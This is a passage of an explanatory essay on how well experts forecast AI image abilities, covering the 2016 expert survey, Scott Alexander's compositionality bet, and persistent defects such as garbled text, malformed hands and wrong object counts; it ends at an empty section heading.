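Half the respondents estimated when the chance that AI could do a task would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the point at which the average reached 50%. This gave 9.4 years, or about late 2025, for recognition from one picture, and 11.6 years, or about early 2028, for video from a new angle.

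Those decimals suggest more precision than the answers had. On sorting unseen classes, the people who gave years, of whom there were only ten, had a median of 4.5 years, or the end of 2020. The people who gave probabilities had a median of 50% within ten years, or the middle of 2026. Respondents also seem to have liked round numbers. In the figures from AI Impacts, 15 of the 32 tasks have a median wait of exactly ten years, including new-angle video. Many respondents may have used "ten years" to mean little more than that they could imagine the task being done, but not soon.

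They also disagreed a lot. Seventeen people estimated how long it would take for recognition from one picture to have an even chance of being feasible, and their answers ranged from zero years, meaning it was already feasible, to 50.

### The missing question

Grace's team developed the questions in interviews with machine-learning researchers, so the absence of text-to-image generation is weak evidence that it was not prominent among the abilities those researchers thought worth forecasting. They had thought about machines that make other things, since the list includes reading a text aloud indistinguishably from a voice actor (9 years), producing a song that listeners could mistake for a particular artist's (10.8 years), composing a top-forty hit (11.4 years) and writing a bestseller (33 years).

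The idea of generating images from text was already known. In May 2016, while the survey was open, Scott Reed and colleagues published a GAN that drew small pictures of birds and flowers from written captions. The survey's description of the one-picture task also mentions recent work on generation.

If the respondents had been asked about realistic pictures and had treated them like realistic speech and music, they would have given a 50% chance of success by some date between 2025 and 2028, three to six years after OpenAI's DALL-E 2. This is only a guess, because GANs could already make small pictures in 2016, and respondents might have thought pictures were easier to generate than songs.

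### From GANs to Stable Diffusion

The main systems appeared in this order:

| Date | System | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | First GANs | Digits, small faces and tiny colour photographs, with no text input |
| May 2016 | Reed's text-to-image GAN | Small pictures of birds and flowers from captions |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN (Nvidia) | Convincing faces 1,024 pixels square, with no text input |
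| January 2021 | DALL-E (OpenAI) | Pictures 256 pixels square from a wide range of prompts |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Larger and much more realistic pictures, at first for a limited group of users |
| May 2022 | Imagen (Google) | Comparable realism, with no public release at the time |
| June 2022 | Parti (Google) | Comparable realism by a different method, also unreleased |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI and academic partners) | Realistic pictures from a model that anyone could download |

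A forecaster who followed the quality of GAN-generated faces from 2014 to 2018 could reasonably have predicted that photorealistic pictures would come soon. StyleGAN was trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a refined version a year later removed some of its visible flaws. But faces are a narrow subject, and StyleGAN could not generate images from written descriptions, so the trend gave no indication of when users would be able to type a description of any scene and get a picture of it.

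That ability came largely from language modelling. DALL-E represents a picture as a grid of 32 by 32 codes, each chosen from a vocabulary of 8,192. OpenAI trained a network on about 250 million captioned pictures to predict each code from the caption and the codes before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. To make a picture, the program generates the 1,024 codes one at a time, then converts them into pixels. Someone following only image research could easily have missed this approach, because the same kind of network was better known for writing text.

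DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion used diffusion instead. Parti, released within a month of Imagen, went back to predicting codes, with a much larger network, and its pictures were about as good as Imagen's. Such similar results from quite different methods make it less likely that text-to-image depended on one unforeseeable invention, and more likely that it depended on large networks and large collections of captioned pictures. Both systems came from Google, though, so the two teams may have shared more than is apparent from their methods.

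When text-to-image generation arrived depends on the standard used. A 2016 forecast that computers would "make pictures from text" had already come true if small pictures of birds were enough. The examples released at DALL-E's launch covered a much wider range of subjects, but they did not show how often the system succeeded. OpenAI had generated 512 pictures for each prompt and displayed the 32 that CLIP ranked highest. Realism and wide public use came in 2022, although DALL-E 2 still often mixed up the objects in a complicated prompt.

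### New-angle video came early

In March 2020 researchers at Berkeley, Google and San Diego introduced neural radiance fields, or NeRF, which came close to the third image task. A NeRF is a small network that stores one scene. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction, and its output is the colour at that point and how much light the point blocks. To find the colour of a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene, samples points along it, and adds up

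(share of the ray not blocked by nearer points) × (share blocked at this point) × (colour at this point).

During training, the program compares each pixel it computes with the same pixel in a real photograph and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. To match enough photographs taken from different positions, the network has to place surfaces roughly where they really are. The program can then compute views from new positions, and a series of these views makes a video.

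The first NeRFs handled only still scenes of limited size, needed to know where each photograph was taken from, and took a day or more to train for each scene. They could not fill in a room that no photograph showed. By 2023, later versions could produce smooth flights through whole houses, but usually from many hundreds of photographs rather than one short video. A generous judge would say the task was done in 2020, while a stricter one might say 2023 or object even then to the number of photographs.

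Both of those years are well before early 2028. One early result does not refute a median forecast, but among the respondents who gave years, the median wait for a 10% chance was five years, or mid-2021. If the first NeRFs count, the task was met before then.

### Levermore's verdicts on the image tasks

When Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in early 2023, he judged that sorting unseen classes and new-angle video had become feasible and that recognition from one picture had not. After his rounding down, the three forecasts score as follows:

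| Task | Probability at the cut-off | Verdict | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting unseen classes | 50% | Feasible | 0.25 |
| New-angle video | 10% | Feasible | 0.81 |
| Recognition from one picture | 10% | Not feasible | 0.01 |

The average penalty for the three image tasks is 0.36, compared with his published Brier score of 0.19 for all 32 tasks. The experts did worse on the image tasks almost entirely because of new-angle video. If a stricter judge rejected the verdict on that task, the average for the image tasks would fall to 0.09 and the overall score to 0.16.

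The other two verdicts are also debatable. The description of the task about unseen classes includes the word "correctly" but no accuracy threshold. The task is also meant to use classes the system has never seen, and a model trained on pictures from much of the web has probably seen nearly all of them. The one-picture task has the same problem. A platypus was a reasonable example in 2016, but a web-trained model has seen many captioned platypuses, so a fair test now needs a newly invented object. The median date for that task, late 2025, has passed, but that doesn't show whether a system can do it.

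Two days after publishing, Levermore reversed his verdicts on two tasks unrelated to images. He decided that machines had not met the standard for beating the best StarCraft players, and that they had met the one for explaining their moves in games. The total stayed at ten, but the Brier score rose to 0.21. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast gets the same penalty whether or not the standard is met. The whole increase came from the other change, which depended on a disputable judgment about whether a machine's explanations would satisfy a layman.

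In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted only two of the 2016 tasks as achieved by January 2022, winning at poker and beating professional testers at Atari games. Neither task involves generating or classifying images. They credited the Atari result to a DeepMind system from March 2020, but Levermore, scoring the tasks three years after that system appeared, still counted the Atari task as unmet.

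None of these scores includes a penalty for omitting text-to-image generation. Suppose the 2016 list had contained it as a 33rd task, the respondents' answers had implied a 10% chance by the cut-off, and Levermore had counted DALL-E 2 as success. His original score would have risen from 0.19 to 0.21. A few more omissions like this would have made the experts look clearly worse than someone who answered 50% to everything. People who write such lists can only include abilities they have already thought of, so the scores probably make AI look more predictable than it was.

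### The same tasks in later surveys

In late 2019, with some replies in March 2020, Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 of the 32 tasks. They left out new-angle video, and the first NeRF paper appeared in the same month as their last replies. They added four tasks, about finding software flaws, winning a hacking contest, driving and assembling an IKEA chair, but again nothing about making pictures. The median answers for the two image tasks that remained were:

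| Task | Years to an even chance, 2016 | Years to an even chance, 2019 | Chance within ten years, 2016 | Chance within ten years, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition from one picture | 8 | 10 | 25% | 60% |
| Sorting unseen classes | 4.5 | 5 | 50% | 98% |

These answers contradict each other. Among people who gave years, the forecast for recognition from one picture moved about five years later, from mid-2024 to late 2029. Among people who gave probabilities, it moved much earlier. In 2016 they gave it a 60% chance only by 2036, and in 2019 they gave it the same chance by 2029.

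Changes in the questions may explain much of this. Respondents gave chances for 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016, and for 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019. Ten years was therefore the longest period in 2019 instead of the shortest, and people may have raised their answers for it to leave room for lower ones at 1 and 5 years. Respondents in 2016 also estimated when a task would be feasible, while those in 2019 estimated when someone would have done it and made the result public, which should push dates later. Each median comes from only 10 to 25 people, so the surveys are weak evidence that researchers became either more or less optimistic about vision.

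The 2023 survey had far more respondents, with 2,778 researchers in total and around 250 for each task. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked again about all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey, including any they thought machines could already do. A 2022 survey had also repeated these tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier.

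In 2023, three years after NeRF, the survey again produced a future date for new-angle video. This was unavoidable because each respondent's curve begins at the date of the survey, so the combined forecast always falls after it, even for a task that most people consider finished. Some respondents may not have known about NeRF, and others may have read "a short video" strictly. We can't tell which from the combined date, and it is not good evidence that the task was still undone.

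At least six of the seven tasks added to the 2023 survey concerned software, machine-learning research, mathematics or electrical wiring. Stable Diffusion had been public for a year by then, so a question about generating images from text could no longer have tested foresight.

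## Would image generators learn to combine objects as instructed?

By 2025 the best image generators could draw most scenes with three or four objects as instructed, which DALL-E 2 had usually failed to do in 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander won a bet that this would take no more than three years, although he had first suggested it would take only a few months. Critics who thought the problem needed a fundamentally different kind of AI have lost much of their evidence, but in 2025 they could still easily find longer or stranger prompts that the models got wrong.

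### A red sphere on a blue cube

In 2022 Alexander asked DALL-E 2 for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. As he showed in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, the pictures had most of the right shapes and colours, and the sphere was on top of the cube more often than would happen by chance. But DALL-E 2 mixed up which colour and position belonged to which shape. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which here means giving each object the attributes and relations that the prompt assigns to it.

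A likely cause was the way DALL-E 2 processed its prompts. According to *A Friendly Face* (2023), one network turned the prompt into the kind of vector CLIP would produce for a matching picture, and another drew a picture from that vector. Anything missing from CLIP's vectors was therefore likely to be missing from the picture.

CLIP had learned by picking out the right caption for each picture from a large batch. If a photograph shows a red ball on a blue cube and the other captions are about dogs and kitchens, the words "red", "blue", "ball" and "cube" are enough to find the match, whatever their order. A caption about a blue ball on a red cube would have forced CLIP to learn which colour went with which object, but a batch rarely contained such a caption.

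*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) tested how much CLIP had learned about word order. A "bag of words" is a caption treated as an unordered set of words. When two captions differed only in which object came first, CLIP chose the right one 56% of the time for spatial relations and 61% for verbs, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the other models scored near or below chance. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) later found that CLIP confuses which attribute belongs to which object when it matches text to pictures, but not within the text or the picture alone.

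A stronger language network seemed like a natural remedy. A model that learns to predict words in ordinary text has to keep track of their order, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" lead to different stories. Google's Imagen took its text vectors from a large language model of this kind. In 2022, Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of DALL-E 2's problems after "a few months of future research".

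### The sceptics' case

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tested the system on 14 prompts, all harder than the ones people usually showed off, and got ten images for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but no prompt produced ten correct images.

When a prompt named only two or three objects, DALL-E 2 almost always included them all. An attribute in the prompt usually appeared somewhere in the image, but not always on the right object. Researchers testing it asked for a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every image had a donkey, a cat, a rope and some creature with many legs, but none had more than one of the relations right. We would expect this from a generator that uses the words in a prompt but not the way they fit together. The researchers thought the best of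 ten images was a reasonable measure for an artist choosing among drafts, but far too lenient for AI that people must trust in safety-critical work.

*DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from a more systematic test of eight grammatical phenomena, including passives, word order, comparatives and negation.

Marcus gave the best-known example in *Horse rides astronaut* (May 2022). Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but all four published attempts at a horse riding an astronaut failed. Some defenders suggested that it failed because it had learned that horses don't ride people. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, got the picture by asking for a horse riding on the astronaut's shoulders. Marcus concluded that Imagen could draw the scene and that the problem was in connecting the language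 to the image. He doubted that similar systems would do better, because they treat a prompt as a string of words and don't work out its grammatical structure.

Neyshabur's picture is good evidence for Marcus's diagnosis. Marcus's forecast is less well supported, because a network can learn to represent structure that nobody programmed into it. He also acknowledged that Google had not let him try Imagen, so he was relying on a few published images.

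Vitor, a commenter on Alexander's blog, wrote that the failures came from the lack of "an actual internal world model" and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building an AI with general human-level intelligence. He offered to bet on it.

### The bet and its rounds

Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that critics kept publishing simple tasks that a language model failed, and that a later model would then succeed at many of them. He judged that a recent version of GPT-3 correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in 2020. He expected the same of image generators, with a much bigger but basically unchanged "DALL-E-3" solving all these problems in a year or two. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus relayed Ernest Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only prompts the old model had failed,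 so he could not have noticed if the new one had become worse at others.

Alexander and Vitor bet $100 in June 2022. On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator available and use it to make ten images for each of five prompts. He would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement. Robots could replace people in the prompts because some models were restricted from drawing people.

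The table shows how each prompt fared. The numbers for DALL-E 3 are correct images out of ten.

| Scene and style | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022: Alexander's verdict | Imagen, September 2022: Surge AI's verdict | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in the raven's mouth (stained glass) | No | No | No | No (0) | Yes |
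| Man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat (oil painting) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (9) | Yes |
| Child riding a llama through a desert, bell on the llama's tail (digital art) | No | Yes | No | No (0) | Yes |
| Astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick (3D render) | No | No | No | No (0) | Yes |
| Farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball (pixel art) | No | Yes | No | Yes (2) | Yes |
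| Prompts passed | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won. A Google employee had run the prompts through Imagen, with robots instead of people. Surge AI, which labels data for AI developers, asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. They clearly accepted only the cat. They split five to five on the best llama picture, in which the supposed bell looked more like a globe. Other workers, who had to guess the prompts from the pictures, never mentioned a bell on the llama's tail.

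Surge AI also had 20 workers compare Imagen with DALL-E 2 on the same prompts. They preferred Imagen for three prompts and DALL-E 2 for two, so Imagen's stronger language network did not make a decisive difference here. Alexander withdrew his claim.

Surge AI's founder tried again in January 2024. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that Midjourney failed on all five prompts and DALL-E 3 on three. Two of DALL-E 3's fox pictures were close, so Chen asked people who did not know the prompt to describe them. They said one fox was floating in front of the astronaut, not in the astronaut's arms. One person thought the other fox was sticking its tongue out, another saw a cherry in its mouth, and nobody mentioned lipstick.

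By Alexander's count, Google's Imagen 3 passed three prompts in December 2024, enough to win. He could not reach Chen for a verdict, so he let the bet continue. On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o, whose image generator OpenAI had released in March. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that the model got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. He was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

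Alexander was right to bet, but his other forecasts were too optimistic. The problems did not go away in a few months, and the real DALL-E 3 passed only two prompts. GPT-4o also differed from DALL-E 2 in more than size. It generates a picture piece by piece, much as ChatGPT generates text, instead of using diffusion (Willison 2026). The change of method probably doesn't fully explain the result, since *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024) had found that, among earlier models, diffusion was better at compositional prompts. The result is strong evidence against Vitor's view that the problem was as hard as general intelligence, but weaker evidence for Alexander's view that size alone would solve it.

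### Forecasters who expected a win in 2023

Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) opened in December and required Chen to agree that a model had won. The 85 forecasters gave this a 90% chance. They were wrong, as Chen judged that DALL-E 3 had not won the bet. Alexander later wrote that prediction markets had put the chance at 62%, without saying which ones.

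The two figures probably come from different platforms, since Chen's article mentions both the Metaculus question and a market on Manifold, where people trade with play money. They may also come from different dates. In both cases the forecasters thought a win was more likely than not. The Brier penalty is 0.81 for a 90% forecast and 0.38 for a 62% forecast.

The miss was narrow, because one more acceptable fox would have been enough. Some forecasters may have judged the technology well but expected Chen to be less strict. Chen wrote in January 2024 that he was still confident the bet would be won by 2025, and he was right.

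### How hard was the test?

Allowing ten attempts makes a test much easier. Suppose a model gets one image in ten right and its attempts are independent. All ten images for a prompt will be wrong with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, so the model has a 65.1% chance of passing each prompt. Its chance of passing at least three of the five is

10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ ≈ 0.77.

A model that got only one image in ten right would therefore win the bet for Alexander about three times in four. With one image per prompt, his chance would be less than 1%. Vitor soon realised that counting only the best of ten images made the bet too generous to Alexander.

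Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, added that five prompts were far too few and that Alexander had tried several models and reported a win for the best one. He preferred Winoground, a 1,600-item test in which a model matches two pictures to two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People scored about 90%, but no model did much better than chance.

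The 77% figure assumes that all the prompts were equally hard, but DALL-E 3's results show that they weren't. The model got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22%. If every image had had a 22% chance of being right, it would have had a better than 99% chance of winning. But nine of the correct images were for the cat prompt and two were for the farmer, and it failed all 30 attempts at the other three prompts. More attempts help little when a model almost never produces a particular combination, so the rule was stricter in practice than the calculation suggests. It mainly measured how many of the five combinations a model could draw at all.

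GPT-4o did much more than the bet required, getting all five pictures right on the first try. A model that got such pictures right half the time would have only a 1 in 32 chance of doing that. So GPT-4o was probably reliable on these prompts, although the result does not show how it would do on others.

### Published prompts and new ones

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but not the larger point. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on pictures made to match them. He wrote that he found half a dozen new failures in less than an hour. In one, he asked for five characters in a row, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o got it wrong on four consecutive attempts. It succeeded with a scientist in a nightclub holding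 a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and Marcus called it markedly better than DALL-E 2.

If GPT-4o had only memorised well-known prompts, it should have failed when they were slightly changed. A reader of Astral Codex Ten tried altered versions of two prompts that Marcus had used against Imagen in 2022. One altered prompt described a stack of coloured blocks with new colours and shapes, and the other described a horse riding a cowboy. By the reader's account, ChatGPT drew both correctly, though for the horse and cowboy it first suggested a particular scene and asked whether to draw it. The test covered only two pictures, judged by one person, and a developer could have trained on many variants, but the results still make simple memorisation less likely.

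Results were also mixed on objects with unusual parts. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that in November 2024, ChatGPT was asked for a violin with strings but no bridge and included the bridge in all three attempts. In July 2025 it drew the violin correctly. But it still drew a full cup of coffee with holes through the sides, and when challenged it agreed that the coffee would leak out.

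Marcus's row of characters tests whether a model can match each detail to the right character, such as a top hat to the right head, and by 2025 the best generators were much better at this. The five-legged dog adds a separate difficulty, because the model must depart from what dogs normally look like. Vision-language models have a similar difficulty when they count the legs of altered animals.

Alexander also published an image that GPT-4o did not get quite right. He had asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper that announced his win, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. One reader pointed out that the shoulder the raven sat on was not properly attached to the fox.

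Long prompts are hard even for a fairly reliable model. If it gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently, it will get four details all right 81% of the time and eight all right 66% of the time. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once. He expected models to overcome the difficulty by drawing part of a picture, checking it against the prompt and then continuing, but admitted he could not prove this.

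### Larger tests

A large collection of prompts is better evidence than a few chosen by either side. The best-known collection for compositionality is T2I-CompBench, whose expanded version, *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), has 8,000 prompts in eight categories, with 300 prompts in each for testing. Three categories pair objects with colours, shapes or textures, three cover positions and interactions, and two cover numbers of objects and complex scenes. Some combinations are deliberately unrealistic, so that a model cannot succeed by reproducing familiar scenes.

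The original scoring is automatic. For colours and shapes, a question-answering model checks the picture. For interactions, one of the measures is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture, but CLIP is poor at noticing when two objects have swapped roles. *CompAlign* (2025) points out that most of the prompts involve at most two objects, which is simpler than any of Alexander's five. *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) examined 100 of the complex prompts and found 22% of them subjective or contradictory.

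Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Think, Plan, Paint*, used a large vision-language model as the grader instead, so their scores are not comparable with older ones. They also wrote 500 harder prompts with several linked conditions, for example four balloons of which two are red and not next to each other. These are some of their scores, out of 100:

| Model | Colour | Shape | Position | Harder prompts |
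|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (2023) | 69.4 | 64.1 | 68.3 | 47.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 90.4 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-Image-1, used in GPT-4o (2025) | 95.7 | 92.3 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| FLUX.2-Dev (2025) | 97.2 | 90.7 | 97.6 | 89.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro (2025) | 94.4 | 88.7 | 98.5 | 95.3 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 did well on simple positions but much worse when the conditions were linked. GPT-Image-1 did about equally well on both. This supports Alexander's impression that GPT-4o was a real improvement and that its success on his five prompts was not just luck. But vision-language models miss details too, so a score of 95 does not mean people would accept 95% of the pictures.

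An older test, GenEval, seems to show a much bigger remaining problem. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-1 scores 0.84 overall but only 0.61 for giving attributes to the right objects. Much of this shortfall may come from grading errors. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 review 227 pictures from its own system that GenEval's grader had rejected, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them, or 84%, to be correct. If the same share of GPT-Image-1's rejected pictures were correct, its 0.61 would rise to about 0.94. This estimate is rough because the review covered a different system and GPT-5.5 may have been too lenient, but it is close to the colour score in the table. *EPIC* considered GenEval largely saturated and relied on a newer version, GenEval 2.

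### The horse and the astronaut since 2022

The horse-and-astronaut prompt stayed difficult for years. Marcus reported in *It's like déjà vu all over again* that Google's Gemini produced the picture only after repeated requests, and then in just one of three images. In June 2025, when Alexander's bet ended, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's newest model, Imagen 4, had failed all four attempts and also got the coloured blocks wrong. OpenAI's o3 did better on some of his old examples, so whether the problem looked solved in mid-2025 depended partly on which company's model people tried.

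In April 2026 someone asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle. The picture, which Willison reproduces, has all four in the right order, though the astronaut has grasping toes and the model added a road sign. One picture that someone chose to post is weak evidence of reliability. The horse riding an astronaut and the pelican on a bicycle were also well-known tests by then, so the training data may have included pictures of each. But the combination was probably new, and Marcus had said these systems could not reliably arrange familiar parts in new ways as a prompt directs.

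Marcus predicted in 2025 that clear failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in large language models. He did not say how long the prompts could be or how many attempts the model would get. Alexander's bet specified both, but people still disagreed about the results, including whether a basketball was red.

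## Were garbled text, deformed hands and wrong counts lasting defects?

Garbled text and deformed hands have mostly faded as defects, and counting has improved the least. By 2026 the best image generators could write a short sign or headline but still had trouble with long or tightly specified passages. Extra fingers seem to have become uncommon, though few measurements cover the newest systems. Wrong counts are now rare for two to four objects but still normal for a dozen or more. The people who described these defects in 2022 and 2023 seldom said how long they would last, so few of their statements are as definite as Alexander's bet.

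### Garbled text

OpenAI wrote in 2022 that DALL-E 2 "struggles at producing coherent text", and the notes for a Stable Diffusion release that year listed illegible text as a known limitation. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022), Liu, Garrette and colleagues quoted both statements and traced much of the problem to the network that encodes the prompt.

Before a prompt reaches that network, a program splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number. A rare word becomes several pieces, but a common word is usually a single piece, and its number contains no information about its letters. In T5, the language network that Imagen uses, 87% of the most common English words are single pieces. The network can learn what such a word means from the sentences around it, but it has to learn the spelling indirectly, perhaps from pronunciation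 guides on the web.

In a text-only spelling test, the largest T5 got 66% of the most common words right. ByT5, which processes text one byte at a time (one letter, in English), got 98%. The team then trained image generators with each kind of network and asked for four pictures of a sign showing each of 500 words. Using networks that process text letter by letter raised accuracy from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones.

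The mistakes fit this explanation too. Generators that read text in whole pieces wrongly added "-ed" in 11% of their pictures of irregular past tenses, such as "fighted" for "fought", while generators that read individual letters never did. The piece-reading generators also got at least a tenth of the common words wrong in all four pictures of each word, so asking again would not have helped.

Making models larger also improved spelling. In June 2022 Google showed images that four sizes of its generator Parti, from 350 million to 20 billion adjustable numbers, had made from the same prompt. The prompt asked for a kangaroo holding a sign that said "Welcome Friends!", and the writing became legible as the model grew. But Google chose that prompt, and in the 2022 spelling test Parti did worse than every generator that read individual letters. A much larger text-only model, with 540 billion adjustable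 numbers, could spell more than 99% of English words even though it read text in pieces rather than individual letters. Liu and colleagues thought models of that size were infeasible for most applications. That may have changed by 2025, when OpenAI released an image generator as part of GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model whose size the company has not published.

Even the generators that read letters sometimes dropped, doubled or merged them. These errors come from drawing, not spelling, and they become more likely as the text gets longer, so a generator can improve a great deal and still fail on a full page. If a generator draws each character correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get a five-letter word right 90% of the time but a 50-character line only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Getting 90% of such lines right requires about 99.8% accuracy per character, and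 at that accuracy a 500-character notice would be fully right only 37% of the time.

The hardest recent test of text in generated images is part of *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a collection of 801 prompts on which leading generators often failed. One prompt asks for a printed page with 12 rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". A picture passes only if it meets every hard condition in the prompt. On the prompts about text, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 of 2025 passed 11%, its GPT-Image-2.5 of 2026 passed 30%, and Google's Nano Banana Pro passed 42%. Because the team chose difficult prompts, these scores don't measure how often generators get an ordinary shop sign wrong.

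GPT-Image-2.5's pass rate on text rose from 30% to 62% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. A rewritten prompt can supply all 12 rhymes, so the generator only has to copy them. Many of the failures on the original prompts probably came from difficulty working out what to write, which is a different defect from the nonsense lettering of 2022.

### Hands

In 2023, counting the fingers was common advice for spotting an AI-generated picture. The advice was about the generators of the time, but anyone who treated it as a permanent rule was in effect forecasting that the defect would last.

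*HandEval* (2025) gives the usual explanation for bad hands, that they take up little of most pictures and have a complicated structure. Fingers bend at many joints and often hide behind one another or behind whatever the hand is holding. A hand in a training photograph may therefore show anything from no fingers to five, and a caption such as "a woman drinking coffee" doesn't mention fingers at all. Stable Diffusion also worked on compressed pictures, with one cell for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, so a hand 64 pixels wide was only eight cells across, or fewer than two per finger.

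An extra finger also looks fine close up, because fingers in photographs are usually next to other fingers. The mistake only shows when someone counts all the fingers.

Measured error rates are scarce. *Prompt-Propose-Verify* (2023) describes a small test of SDXL, the 2023 version of Stable Diffusion. Of 100 pictures of hands, 97 had distinct fingers, and the most common number of fingers was six. Standard automatic tests don't help much, because the object detectors they use can count people but not fingers. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) acknowledged this limitation in their own test, *GenEval*. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) counts a hand as wrong only if it has six or more fingers, since real photographs often hide a finger but almost never show an extra one. That rule is sensible, but it misses every hand with too few fingers.

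Some researchers repaired hands after the image had been generated. *HandRefiner* (2023) estimates a three-dimensional hand shape from the malformed hand, converts that shape into a map of distances from the camera, and has a diffusion model repaint that part of the picture to match. Of 100 such maps made from malformed hands, 97 showed a palm with five fingers. *HandCraft* (2024) uses a similar method and reports that even carefully written prompts often failed to prevent malformed hands.

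The generators themselves also improved. Midjourney's fifth version, released in March 2023, drew five-fingered hands much more often than earlier versions. In October 2025, *HandEval* still called extra and missing fingers frequent, even in the most advanced generators. But the generators it names are Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney, names that also cover models from 2022 or earlier, so its claim is weak evidence about the best systems of 2025.

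The newest generators may have trouble drawing extra fingers when asked, though earlier ones added them by accident. While building their test, Hu and colleagues wrote sample prompts that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 typically got wrong. One was for a fictional chat screenshot in which a user requests a hand with five fingers and gets a realistic one with six. But the prompt has several other requirements, so the six-fingered hand may not be the part that fails.

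An extra finger is still useful evidence that a picture was generated. *HandEval* cites a picture that people shared as a photograph of a boy who had survived an earthquake on the border between Nepal and Tibet. A six-fingered hand helped to expose it. But five fingers were never good evidence that a picture was real, and they become weaker evidence as generators improve. If a generator adds a finger in 5% of its pictures, counting fingers will miss the other 95%.

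### Why seven apples are hard

When asked for seven apples, a diffusion model can make every patch of the picture look right and still draw the wrong number, because the number is a property of the whole picture. The model works on every region at once and keeps no running total, whereas someone drawing by hand would add one apple at a time and stop at seven. While the picture is still mostly noise, two neighbouring blobs may become two apples or merge into one. The training pictures don't help much either, because most photographs show only a few objects of a kind and many captions give no number.

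*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more training would fix wrong counts. The researchers pasted between 1 and 50 drawings of an object onto grey backgrounds, so that every count was exact, and trained three existing models further on up to 500,000 of these pictures. No model produced the exact number requested more than 23% of the time, and training on more than 5,000 pictures didn't help. When the researchers asked for 30 to 50 objects, each pattern of starting noise tended to produce a particular number of objects regardless of the number requested. They concluded that the weakness is inherent to the design of diffusion models.

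That conclusion is too strong. The training made the models much better at approximate counting. After only 1,000 pictures, the smallest model's average error fell from 17 objects to about 5. The researchers also adjusted only a small add-on to each model, so they did not test training a larger model from the start. In the *GenEval* experiments, the largest of three sizes of one generator counted best, scoring 0.66 against 0.53 and 0.57 for the other two, though only on small numbers.

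Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, separated the effects of the requested number and the starting noise. They kept the noise fixed, changed only the number in the prompt, and had people who hadn't seen the prompt count the objects in 3,088 pictures. Between two and eight objects, asking for more nearly always produced more. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stopped following the requested number soon after ten. When the request changed from 12 to 25, the picture kept its layout, but the count rose or fell by about as much as it would have with new noise. The noise therefore fixed the layout in this model but not the count, which differs from what Zhao and colleagues found in their specially trained model.

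### How well generators count

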